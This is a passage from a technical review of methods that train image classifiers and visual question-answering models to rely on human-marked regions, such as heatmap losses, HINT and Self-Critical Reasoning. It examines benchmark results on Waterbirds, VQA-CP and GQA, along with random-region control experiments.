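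The method needed few annotated images. With boxes on only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, the energy score rose by up to 23 points while F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images did about as well as boxes on all of them. For these runs, Rao and colleagues made λ for the energy loss a hundred times larger to give the few annotated images enough weight. The heatmaps therefore improved on new images after very little annotation. Premise 3 requires this, but it also requires the network's reliance to change on new images, which an energy score can't measure.

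Rao and colleagues also made the training boxes 10%, 25% or 50% larger, then scored the heatmaps against the original boxes. The results hardly changed with the energy loss but got markedly worse with L1. The loose box in the toy case shows why. Faruqui and Dubey avoid box-filling losses for chest X-rays for the same reason. An abnormality rarely fills its box, and they say rewarding a full box would teach the model to "spread its evidence over healthy regions".

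### Waterbirds-100 and the reversed task

Waterbirds-100 is a better test of reliance. Its images combine birds with land or water backgrounds. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, but in the test images, each kind is equally likely to be on either.

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, used this dataset with masks from a model that links images and text. They applied the right-reasons penalty with absolute values instead of squares, and reported a 15% improvement on the worst group. Rao and colleagues took two tasks from that paper. In the usual task, the network should identify the bird, and the mask is the area inside the bounding box. In the reversed task, it should identify the background, and the mask is the area outside the box.

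Rao and colleagues used boxes on 1% of the training images and averaged over four runs. They chose when to stop training using only images in which bird and background agreed, so the conflicting images played no part in that choice. These are the percentages correct for a B-cos network with the loss applied at the input layer:

| Task and loss | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
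|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, no heatmap loss | 43.4 | 37.2 | 68.7 |
| Bird, L1 | 51.1 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
| Bird, energy | 56.1 | 40.4 | 71.2 |
| Background, no heatmap loss | 56.6 | 62.8 | 80.1 |
| Background, L1 | 58.8 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
| Background, energy | 62.8 | 70.2 | 83.6 |

Rao and colleagues treat waterbirds on land as the worst group, and report that accuracy on it rose from 43.4% to 51.1% with L1 and 56.1% with the energy loss. But accuracy on landbirds on water was lower than that in every bird-task row. If worst-group accuracy means the lowest accuracy of any group, it rose only from 37.2% to 40.4% with the energy loss and didn't rise with L1.

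The reversed task is informative because the two tasks differ only in their masks and in the correct answers on the test images. The training images and labels are identical, since "waterbird" and "water" apply to the same training pictures. Without a heatmap loss, the same network serves for both tasks, which is why 43.4 and 56.6 add up to 100.

For a waterbird on land, the bird and the background point to opposite answers, so the network's answer shows which one it followed. The network trained without a heatmap loss followed the background 56.6% of the time. Training with the energy loss lowered this to 43.9% when the masks marked the bird and raised it to 62.8% when they marked the background.

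The position of the mask must have changed what the network used, because there were gains in both tasks, which need opposite answers on these images. If the extra loss had only reduced overfitting, or made networks favour birds wherever the mask was, that might explain a gain in one task but couldn't explain gains in both. Testing both tasks is the control that GAIN's camera experiment lacked, and gains in both support premise 2 more strongly than a gain in one would.

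The change was still modest. Even with the energy loss and masks on the birds, the network classified 44% of waterbirds on land and 60% of landbirds on water according to the background.

For an ordinary ResNet-50, the layer at which the loss was applied mattered more than the choice between L1 and energy. At the last convolutional layer, where the heatmap is almost the same as Grad-CAM, the energy loss raised overall accuracy on the bird task from 70.8% to 78.1%, and L1 raised it to 77.8%. At the input layer, the energy loss lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land from 53.7% to 47.9%, and it lowered overall accuracy in the reversed task from 78.1% to 75.1%. Rao and colleagues suggest that input-level heatmaps for ordinary networks are too noisy to optimise well.

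Scores on Waterbirds-100 have risen since then. *AIM* (2025), which uses self-supervised masking instead of human marks, reports 89.1% overall accuracy with a newer network. The same network reached 71.2% with ordinary training.

### Newer comparisons

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared heatmap losses with methods that use the mask to change the picture. They pasted small images of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the label, or a colour tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The shortcut was random in the shifted test images.

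They tested two heatmap losses on input gradients. "Invariance" penalises the share of the heatmap outside the mask, so it is effectively the energy loss. "Alignment" is 1 minus the cosine similarity between heatmap and mask, and it rewards filling the mask evenly. In the toy cases, alignment gives 0.29 both for the heatmap that is half on water and for the one on the boat inside a loose box, so, like L1, it can't distinguish them.

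The other two methods don't use a heatmap. "Sufficiency" trains the network on an extra copy of each picture in which a plain colour replaces everything outside the mask. "Uncertainty" covers the object and trains the network to give every class the same probability.

For ResNet-18, a smaller model than ResNet-50, the two heatmap losses raised the share of the heatmap inside the mask by up to 14 points on average. But they raised accuracy on shifted test data by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 for sufficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ for each method by its accuracy on the shifted test data. This inflates the results for all the methods, but it also means a badly chosen λ is unlikely to explain the small gains from the heatmap losses.

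Sufficiency worked best for the coloured square and for strongly matched backgrounds, where blanking everything outside the object removes the shortcut. It helped less with the colour tint, because the tint covers the object too. Uncertainty rarely helped with any shortcut. That is a little surprising after GAIN's boat experiment, since both methods train the network on pictures with the object missing. However, GAIN lowers only the missing class's score, while uncertainty pushes every class towards the same probability.

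These results are much weaker than those on Decoy MNIST, where the right-reasons penalty removed almost all of the effect of a very similar shortcut. Part of the reason may be that Ross and colleagues penalised the gradient itself, while Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the shortcut's share of the heatmap. As in the toy case, a network can lower that share by reacting more strongly to the object, without reacting less to the shortcut. This is only a guess, because the networks and images also differed.

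Other recent comparisons disagree about which loss is best. *CanopyFormer* (2026) tests two losses on a model that maps forest cover: the squared difference and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which treats the heatmap and its target as probability distributions. The Dice score, which measures how well the predicted forest area overlaps the true one, was 11 points lower with the KL loss than with the squared difference.

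*Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) reports the opposite result for KL. The loss is applied to the model's attention weights, using a mask of the signer's hands and face. On BLEURT, a measure of translation quality, the model scored 36.8 with no guidance, 36.5 with a penalty on attention to the background, and 42.2 with the KL loss, which spreads attention over the whole marked area.

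The background penalty failed because the model could satisfy it by putting all its attention on a few patches inside the mask, which cut off information from the rest of the hands and face. Unlike attention weights, a Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't control what information passes through the network, so a heatmap with only one bright cell inside the box is usually harmless.

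## Attention weights versus gradient importance: human importance-aware tuning

Many models that answer questions about images compute attention weights while producing each answer, and these weights control how much each region contributes. A model can give nearly all its attention to the right region and still answer from the question alone. Training the weights to match human marks therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the marked region, even though it might seem more direct than training a heatmap computed afterwards.

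### How a model can attend to a region and ignore it

Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, introduced the model behind most of these experiments. It won the 2017 VQA Challenge, a public competition, and it answers a question in five steps:

1. An object detector picks out regions that probably contain objects and describes each one with 2,048 numbers, called features.
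2. A second network turns the question into another list of numbers.
3. The model compares each region with the question and computes an attention weight for it. The weights add up to 1.
4. It averages the regions' features using these weights, which gives one summary of the image.
5. It transforms the question and the image summary separately, multiplies the results together number by number, and uses the product to score each candidate answer.

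The question therefore affects the answer twice, through the attention weights in step 3 and directly in step 5. Suppose the question is "What color are the bananas?" and nearly all bananas in the training data are yellow. The model might put 95% of its attention on a bunch of green bananas. But if step 5 produces about the same numbers for green bananas as for yellow ones, the question determines the answer, and the model answers "yellow".

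A simplified model with one feature per region makes this easier to see. Write vᵢ for the feature of region i, aᵢ for its attention weight and q for what the question contributes directly to an answer's score:

score = q + w × Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here w is a parameter in the later layers. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to vᵢ is w × aᵢ. With w = 2 and an attention weight of 0.95 on the bananas, the gradient is 1.9. With w = 0, the attention weight is still 0.95 but the gradient is 0, and the answer depends only on the question.

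A loss on the attention weights can't train w, because the model computes those weights before it uses w. The ordinary answer loss does train w, but when almost every banana is yellow, raising w barely lowers that loss.

Early attempts to supervise attention weights barely changed accuracy. Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network to predict where people would look, then used its maps to supervise another model's attention. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points. Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, raised one model's rank correlation with human maps from 0.276 to 0.517, while its accuracy went from 62.27% to 62.24%. These results show that attention can become much more human-like with almost no change in accuracy.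 They don't prove that the models ignored the image, because both tests used ordinary data, where guessing from the question still helps.

Newer models can also attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied several families of vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a large language model. The deeper layers attended more to the region with the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting that region in the image improved accuracy without any training, so the models had often failed to use evidence that they were able to use.

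*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 100 failures of the model LLaVA-1.5. In about 15% of them, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) follows a similar mistake through the layers of another model, PaliGemma. The picture shows a dog wearing a red collar on a surfboard, and the model's attention was highly concentrated on a single area. The probability of the correct answer, "Yes", rose through the first ten layers but fell sharply at layer 14, and the model answered "No".

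Memorised knowledge may cause some of these errors. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that a model attended to the right details in pictures of altered flags, altered logos and three-legged animals, but often gave a wrong count.

### Human scores and network scores

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which supervises gradients instead of attention weights. Selvaraju also led the work on Grad-CAM.

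The human maps come from VQA-HAT (for "Human ATtention"), which Das and colleagues collected by having online workers sharpen parts of a blurred image. In the version they chose, workers saw the answer to a question about the image but not the sharp original. People who then answered from the partly sharpened images were right 78.7% of the time. In a trial where workers didn't see the answer, the figure was 75.2%. These workers often stopped too early. Asked how many players were visible, a worker might sharpen two, answer "2" and miss a third. The figure was 71.2% in another trial, where workers saw both the answer and the sharp original and had to imagine what somebody without the original would need.

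About 800 workers made the full collection. HINT uses 40,554 of the maps, which cover about 6% of the VQA data.

The answering model works with regions, so Selvaraju and colleagues first convert each map into one score per region. They compare the average value of the human map inside the region with the average outside it:

human score = inside / (inside + outside)

A region gets 0.9 if the map is nine times as strong inside it as outside, and 0.5 if the map is equally strong in both places.

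The network's score for a region is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. Unlike Grad-CAM, HINT doesn't multiply these gradients by the features or remove negative values. The sum estimates how much the answer's score would rise if all the region's features went up slightly together. It can miss some kinds of dependence, because gradients of +3 on one feature and −3 on another cancel out even though the answer is sensitive to both.

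HINT always uses the correct answer, even when the model would give a different one. Selvaraju and colleagues had no human maps for wrong answers and point out that it's hard to define the right evidence for such an answer.

### The ranking loss

Human scores run from 0 to 1, while gradients have no fixed scale. HINT therefore compares only how the regions rank in importance. It finds every pair of regions whose order differs between the human scores and the network's scores, and adds up the gaps between the network's scores for those pairs.

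Suppose an image has three regions:

| Region | Human score | Network score |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Produce stand | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both the human scores and the network's scores rank the bananas and the stand above the ceiling, so those pairs add nothing to the loss. The human scores rank the bananas above the stand, but the network's scores reverse that order. The loss is therefore the gap between the network's scores for the two, |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.4.

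If training moves the bananas to 0.5 and the stand to 0.4, the loss becomes 0. It would also be 0 if the network's scores were 0.41 and 0.40, because the size of the lead doesn't matter. This avoids the problem with GAIN's squared difference, which could penalise a heatmap for having the wrong scale even if it was in exactly the right place.

But the ranking loss has a problem that GAIN's doesn't. If every gradient halves, the loss in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the network ignores the image completely, every gradient is 0 and so is the loss. The ranking loss can therefore reward the very behaviour that HINT is supposed to prevent. Only the usual answer loss, which Selvaraju and colleagues call the task loss, works against this:

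total loss = ranking loss + λ × task loss

Here λ multiplies the task loss, whereas in the earlier recipe it multiplied the explanation loss. Selvaraju and colleagues set λ to 10 for question answering and started from a model they had already trained in the usual way.

The network's region scores are gradients, so lowering the ranking loss requires a second-order gradient, as with Grad-CAM's channel weights. In the simplified model, a region's score is w × aᵢ, and the ranking loss can change both w and the attention weights. In the full model, the loss can change parameters all the way to the final layer.

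### A test with different answer frequencies

The main test uses VQA-CP, where "CP" stands for "changing priors". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by rearranging existing VQA data. They grouped questions with the same opening words and answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", but a question whose answer is "black" goes in another group. In one version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

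A model given only the question got 43.0% right on VQA v2, the ordinary dataset, but 16.0% when trained and tested on the VQA-CP version. A much stronger model that also used the image fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared HINT with the unmodified Bottom-Up Top-Down model and with a version that applied the same ranking loss to attention weights instead of gradients. These are the percentages correct:

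| Model | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
| Attention weights supervised | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |

The important comparison is between the second and third rows, because both methods used the same human maps and the same kind of loss. HINT scored 7.4 points higher on VQA-CP, so supervising gradients must have changed the model in a way that supervising attention weights did not. Selvaraju and colleagues also report a gain of about 5 points over the base model with human maps for just 1.5% of the data.

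However, almost all of HINT's advantage comes from yes/no questions. The published scores imply that these make up about 29% of the test set and so account for roughly 7.1 of the 7.4 points. On "other" questions, such as those about colours or objects, HINT beat attention supervision by only 0.9 points. Attention supervision beat the base model by 2 points on these questions, so calling it ineffective is a bit harsh.

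Yes/no scores on VQA-CP are also easy to raise without using the image. If most answers to one type of question are "yes" in training, most are "no" in the test. Teney, Kafle and colleagues exploited this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) with random guesses that favoured answers that were rare in training. The guesses got 83% of yes/no questions right, far more than HINT. A model can gain a lot on these questions just by relying less on the training frequencies, so the overall score is weak evidence that HINT's model uses the marked regions. The results on "other" questions are better evidence, but HINT gains only 2.9 points over the base model there.

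Teney and colleagues add that the questions with human maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set. That could explain part of HINT's lead over the base model, but it is less likely to explain HINT's lead over attention supervision, which used the same maps.

Later experiments complicate both halves of the comparison. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan got similar gains from random region scores in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). Reich and Schultz found in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) that attention supervision can work well when the input contains the relevant objects.

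HINT's small gain on VQA v2 came from continued training on all the questions, including those without maps, by Selvaraju and colleagues. Shrestha and colleagues note that the VQA-CP result came from tuning only on questions with maps. The two columns therefore don't show that the same tuning procedure improves both scores.

### What the other experiments support

Selvaraju and colleagues argue that HINT works better because gradients reflect the model's decisions more faithfully than attention weights do. To test this, they masked the features of one region at a time and recorded how much the predicted answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.10 with attention weights and 0.48 with gradients.

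This is good evidence for choosing gradients, but it only partly supports premise 1, that the heatmap shows what the model uses, because a correlation of 0.48 leaves plenty of disagreement. Selvaraju and colleagues also don't say whether they ran the test before or after tuning. That matters for premise 2, because training on the gradients could make them a worse guide to what the model uses.

They next checked whether the gradient scores agreed with human maps. For question answering, the rank correlation rose from −0.09 to 0.18 on images outside the training set, so the change in the maps carried over to new images, as premise 3 requires. But this correlation is a measure of plausibility and is close to what the ranking loss trains directly. A correlation of 0.18 is also low for a model that is supposed to rely on the same regions as people.

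Tuning the gradients improved the attention weights too. The overlap (IoU) between the region with the most attention and a separate set of human maps rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

No human maps of this kind existed for captioning, the task of describing an image in a sentence, so Selvaraju and colleagues used object outlines instead. They linked 830 words, such as "child" and "woman", to 80 object categories and applied the ranking loss whenever the model had to produce one of those words. They again used only 6% of the annotations.

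The rank correlation between the gradient scores and the outlines rose from 0.008 to 0.17, but the captions hardly changed. CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match ones people wrote, rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on test images with unusual combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard test. A model that relied less on familiar combinations might show this pattern, but the changes are too small to be strong evidence of this. The experiment mainly shows that maps can become more human-like without much effect on the captions.

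The trust study also used captioning. Workers saw a correct caption and two heatmaps for one of its words, one from the base model and one from the HINT model, and judged which model seemed more reasonable. In 1,000 responses from 42 workers, 49.9% favoured HINT and 33.1% favoured the base model. Showing the same correct caption for both models stopped differences in accuracy from influencing the result, but workers never saw what either model would have written.

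So the study again measures plausibility, or how the heatmaps look to people. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that better grounding makes the model more trustworthy, but the workers could not tell whether either heatmap accurately showed what its model relied on. They could just as easily have trusted a model that still relied on shortcuts if its heatmap looked convincing.

### Relaxing the ranking

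HINT trains the network to reproduce the human order of every pair of regions. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, thought this was unnecessarily strict. Human maps often give high scores to objects that are merely next to the important one, and there is little point in training a model to rank the produce stand above the ceiling.

Their method starts with a short list of objects that might matter, usually 6 of the 36 that the detector finds. The first loss is 0 as long as at least one listed object affects the correct answer as much as every unlisted object does. For each listed object, it adds up the amounts by which unlisted objects exceed it, then takes the smallest total. In the banana example, if the list contains the bananas and the stand, the loss is 0, because the stand's 0.6 is above the ceiling's 0.1. HINT's loss for the same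 scores is 0.4. If only the bananas are on the list, the first loss is also 0.4, because the stand's score is 0.4 higher than theirs.

Wu and Mooney also built the short list without human heatmaps, using either the nouns in people's written explanations, which they matched to detected objects, or just the nouns in the question and answer.

The second loss addresses wrong answers, which HINT does not. In one example, a man is eating a banana and the question is "What is the man eating?" The base model answers "hot dog", the more common answer in training, and the region that most affects that answer is the banana. HINT could make "banana" more sensitive to that region but still leave it less sensitive than "hot dog".

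The self-critical loss uses the listed object that best supports the correct answer and up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one. It penalises each wrong answer by how much more sensitive that answer is to the object than the correct answer is. If the sensitivities were 0.8 for the wrong answer "hot dog" and 0.5 for the correct answer "banana", the difference would be 0.3. The loss multiplies this difference by how different the two answers are in meaning, so "cattle" gets little penalty when the correct answer is "cow".

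With the VQA-HAT maps, the method reached 49.2% on VQA-CP, compared with the 47.7% that Wu and Mooney quote for HINT (slightly above the 46.73% in HINT's own results). Replacing the maps with written explanations gave 49.5%, and replacing them with the nouns in the question and answer gave 48.5%, so the human maps improved on the nouns by less than a point. As with HINT, most of the improvement over the base model was on yes/no questions. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 63.5% to about 62.2%.

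Wu and Mooney also counted how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was. With the VQA-HAT maps, this fell from 35.5% of test questions to 20.4%. Having fewer wrong answers would by itself lower the rate only to about 30%, so the loss seems to have changed the sensitivities on new questions. This gives some support to premise 3, although the test measures gradients, which the method trains directly.

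### From attention to use in newer models

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) similarly distinguishes attending to evidence from using it. The experiments train Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, in two stages. The first adds a special token before the answer and trains its attention to fall mostly inside boxes around the relevant evidence. The second covers those boxes and finds the words in the model's response whose probabilities change. The model then gets a reward for a correct answer if, on average, those words put over twice as much attention on the image as the other words do.

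For the larger version of the model, supervising the special token raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.6 to 49.2, a gain small enough to be noise. Adding the reward raised the average to 51.3, which fits the idea that attention training works better when it takes account of what changes the output. But the reward doesn't train gradients as HINT does, so this result supports HINT only indirectly.

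### The claim for HINT

Selvaraju and colleagues claim that HINT does much more than improve how heatmaps look. They argue that attention supervision teaches a model to predict where people look, but doesn't make it use what is there. HINT trains the link between those regions and the answer, through every layer that produces the answer, "ensuring that human specified regions are actually used by the network". They say the tuned model bases its decisions on the same evidence as people, even on new images, and is right for the right reasons.

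## Whether the human annotation is doing the work

HINT's gain on VQA-CP might come from the human maps or from the extra training, regardless of which regions the maps mark. A control that repeats the training with wrong or random region scores can separate these explanations by showing how much of the gain remains. If the gain remains, it is not evidence for premise 2, because random scores can't teach a model which regions to use.

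### Training on the wrong regions

Shrestha and colleagues ran this control on HINT and on Wu and Mooney's Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR). They trained a Bottom-Up Top-Down model in the usual way, then tuned it on only the questions with human marks. For HINT, the marks were the VQA-HAT maps, which cover about 9% of the questions in VQA-CPv2, the version of VQA-CP built from VQA v2. For SCR, they were regions matched to people's written explanations.

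They then repeated the tuning with three replacements for the human scores:

- **Irrelevant regions.** Each region's score becomes 1 minus its human score. In the banana example, the bananas drop from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ceiling rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so HINT's loss now pushes the network to rank the ceiling first.
- **Fixed random regions.** Each region gets a random score between 0 and 1 and keeps it throughout training.
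- **Changing random regions.** Each region gets a new random score on every pass through the data.

These are the percentages correct, averaged over five runs. The last row is a method that uses no regions at all, explained below.

| Training | VQA-CPv2 test | VQA-CPv2 training | VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
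| HINT, irrelevant | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human regions | 49.1 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant | 49.2 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 49.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random | 49.2 | 69.6 | 61.5 |
| No regions | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human-marked regions and at least 7.9 without them. It worked just as well with scores that changed on every pass, even though such scores can't train a model to prefer any region.

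Shrestha and colleagues compared the versions with Welch's t-test, which estimates how easily chance could produce a difference between two averages. Every version differed clearly from the base model, with p-values that rounded to 0. Within each method, no two versions differed significantly (the lowest p-value was 0.3). A high p-value doesn't prove that two versions are equal, but these differences are at most 0.2 points on gains of 8 or 9.

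They also checked whether the versions got the same questions right and wrong. HINT with human regions agreed with its three controls on 90 to 92% of test questions, compared with 84% for the base model. The controls agreed with each other more often, on 94 to 97%. So the human maps changed some answers, but the model lost about as many correct answers as it gained.

In *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with inverted human scores. HINT reached 47.5% on VQA-CP with the original scores and 47.2% with the inverted ones. Another method that uses human maps also scored almost the same either way.

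### Forgetting which answers are common

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss stops the model from fitting the training data so closely, so it relies less on which answers were common in training. "No" is the more common answer in the VQA-CPv2 training set and "yes" in the test set, so almost anything that makes the model answer "no" less often will improve its test score.

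The scores by question type fit this well. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human regions, and to about 67% with irrelevant or random regions. On "other" questions, every version of HINT stayed within 0.3 points of the base model's 47.2%.

Accuracy on the training questions fell by 8 to 14 points, as expected if the models were losing something that worked there. The models also lost 3 to 5 points on VQA v2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing. Shrestha and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model with better visual grounding (one that bases its answers on the relevant parts of the image) should improve on both the training and the test questions. A model that stops using a shortcut loses the accuracy the shortcut provided, so its training score could fall even if it now relied on the right part of the image. The controls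 are much stronger evidence than the drop in training accuracy.

If the account is right, it should be possible to get the same gain without regions. Shrestha and colleagues tried this with a deliberately crude loss:

total loss = BCE(predictions, correct answers) + λ × BCE(predictions, all zeros)

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which treats each candidate answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. The second term tells the model that every answer is wrong, including the correct one. If p is the model's score for a correct answer, the part of the loss that depends on p is:

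−log p − λ log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model does best by giving the correct answer a score of only 0.5, whatever the picture shows. (The paper's main text sets λ to 1, while its appendix gives 2, which would make the best score a third.)

With the second term applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model reached 48.9% on the test, slightly above HINT and slightly below SCR. Applying it to all the questions gave 48.2%. Again the yes/no questions improved most, to 69.8% in the 1% version. This loss contains no information about where to look, so a gain of 8 or 9 points on this test can't by itself show that a model has learned to look in the right place.

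Han and colleagues found something similar when they trained models against the models' own most confident answers. On VQA-CP, adding this training to an existing method for reducing reliance on the question matched the accuracy of a method that uses human maps, but accuracy on VQA v2 collapsed.

### The smoothing conjecture

None of this explains how a loss on region scores makes a model rely less on common answers. In a roundup of papers on the Alignment Forum, Quintin conjectures that random targets work by shrinking the gradients of the model's output with respect to its input. This would make the model smoother, so a small change in the input would change its output less.

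HINT's ranking loss could have roughly this effect, because it falls when all the gradients shrink. In the banana example, the gaps between the network's scores for the three pairs of regions are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 1. A random ranking contradicts the network's order for each pair half the time, so the loss averages 0.5. If the ranking changes on every pass, the network can't learn it and can lower the average loss only by shrinking the gaps.

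But the conjecture is incomplete, because it isn't clear why being less sensitive to the image would weaken the habit of answering "no". That habit comes from the questions, while the gradients in HINT's loss are with respect to the image regions. The conjecture is also untested on these models, because Shrestha and colleagues don't report the size of the gradients.

Regularisation also can't explain every result for heatmap training. For example, Rao and colleagues found gains in both of their Waterbirds tasks, which need opposite answers. So the random control removes most of the support that HINT's headline result gave to premise 2, but it doesn't show that premise 2 is false for heatmap training in general.

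### What the human regions did change

Training on human-marked regions did improve grounding. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most affected it, as measured by gradients, was among the three most relevant regions according to the human marks. By this measure, 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded, higher in both cases than for the versions trained on irrelevant or random regions. If an image has 36 regions, as in Wu and Mooney's experiments, a region chosen at random would be among the top three about 8% of the time.

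For HINT, the rank correlation between the network's region scores and the human maps supports the same conclusion. It was 0.01 for the base model, 0.10 with human regions, about 0.05 with random regions and slightly below 0 with irrelevant ones. For SCR, it was oddly higher with irrelevant regions (0.058) than with human ones (0.034).

These numbers are still low for methods meant to make models right for the right reasons, since about 70% of HINT's correct answers failed the test. In one example, the models trained on irrelevant and random regions correctly answered "yes" to the question "Is this food sweet?", although the regions that most affected their answers contained no food. Shrestha and colleagues warn that anyone can find examples like this to support either side, so they wanted a measure over the whole test set.

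Their measure also has a weakness, because it uses the same kind of gradient score that HINT trains. It shows that human maps moved the gradients towards the marked regions on test questions better than random maps did, but not how removing those regions would affect the answers.

The effect of human explanations also differed by question type, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. On "other" questions, SCR reached 48.0% with human explanations but only 45.1% with random regions. On yes/no questions, it did better with random regions, scoring 74.7% compared with 70.3% for human explanations. The human marks may therefore have helped where the model had to recognise something, while random marks may have done more to reduce its tendency to answer "no". But Shrestha and colleagues don't test this breakdown for significance, and 48.0% is less than a point above the base model.

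### Whether the training data gave the methods a fair chance

Human marks can help only if the object detector has described the marked regions correctly. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a human mark on the cow trains the model to rely on a region described as a horse. Reich and Schultz argue that such errors are common enough to hide the benefits of grounding methods.

To check, they used GQA, a dataset whose questions are generated from detailed annotations of each image, so it records which objects each question is about. They also replaced the usual region features with ones they could read, consisting of word vectors for the object's name and attributes, plus its coordinates. The model's input contained all the relevant information for only 30% of the training questions and 26 to 27% of the test questions.

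Researchers usually decide which detected regions are relevant by how much they overlap with the human-marked area. This selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 remained when Reich and Schultz also required the right name and attributes, so more than half of the objects selected by overlap were wrong.

They corrected the training data by adding missing objects and fixing wrong descriptions, then marked only the objects that matched in both position and content. They left the test inputs as the detector produced them, but also reported separate scores for questions whose inputs were already complete. These made up about 42,000 of the 161,000 questions in the shifted test. As in VQA-CP, the answer frequencies in that test differ from those in training.

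The table shows the Bottom-Up Top-Down model's percent accuracy on the shifted test. It includes VisFIS, a later method that combines several losses and loses its gain when the supervision is random.

| Method | Ordinary training, all questions | Ordinary training, complete inputs | Corrected training, all questions | Corrected training, complete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding method | 43.2 | 55.9 | 45.4 | 62.5 |
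| Attention supervision | 42.3 | 55.3 | 46.8 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 41.8 | 54.8 | 46.5 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 42.9 | 56.1 | 46.6 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 44.1 | 57.6 | 48.7 | 68.8 |

With ordinary training, attention supervision and HINT made the model slightly worse and SCR made almost no difference, but all four methods helped once the training was corrected. On questions with complete inputs, attention supervision then gained 3.6 points over the model with no grounding method, compared with 1.6 for HINT. That reverses the order Selvaraju and colleagues found, so supervising attention weights is more promising than it looked. Correcting the training inputs without any grounding method gained 6.6 points, more than any of the methods added afterwards.

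If most human marks point to missing or wrong information, they are already partly random, which could plausibly explain why they might do no better than random marks. But Reich and Schultz didn't repeat the random control on the corrected data, so they don't show directly that the gains depend on marking the right objects.

Their closest comparison keeps the corrected inputs but goes back to choosing relevant objects by position alone. With these less accurate marks, the gain on complete inputs fell from 3.6 to 1.5 points for attention supervision and from 6.3 to 3.9 for VisFIS. HINT and SCR also gained less. If the methods were only regularising the model, the accuracy of the marks shouldn't matter this much. The comparison doesn't fully isolate accuracy, though, because the position-based scores vary with overlap, while the content-based scores are binary.

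The gains also didn't carry over well to LXMERT, a transformer model, where only VisFIS clearly helped. With corrected training and complete inputs, LXMERT scored 69.9% without a grounding method, 67.7% with HINT, 70.0% with SCR and 72.7% with VisFIS.

On VQA-HAT, which has the human maps that HINT was designed for, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit from their corrections. With attention supervision, the share of well-grounded questions among those with complete inputs rose from 8.4% to 15.3%, but accuracy fell from 28.6% to 26.6%. They point out that VQA-HAT is harder to correct because its image annotations cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and its questions often need common sense. Still, their positive results come from GQA, where the marks identify the objects mentioned in the question, so those results don't establish that maps of where people looked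 would help in the same way.

A higher score on VQA-CPv2 or the GQA test is also weak evidence of better grounding. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether models needed the relevant objects to do well on several shifted datasets. The Bottom-Up Top-Down model answered 14% of VQA-CPv2 questions correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly with poor grounding. On the GQA test, the figures were 15% and 30%. In both cases, most correct answers came without proper use of the relevant objects.

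### Controls in recent studies

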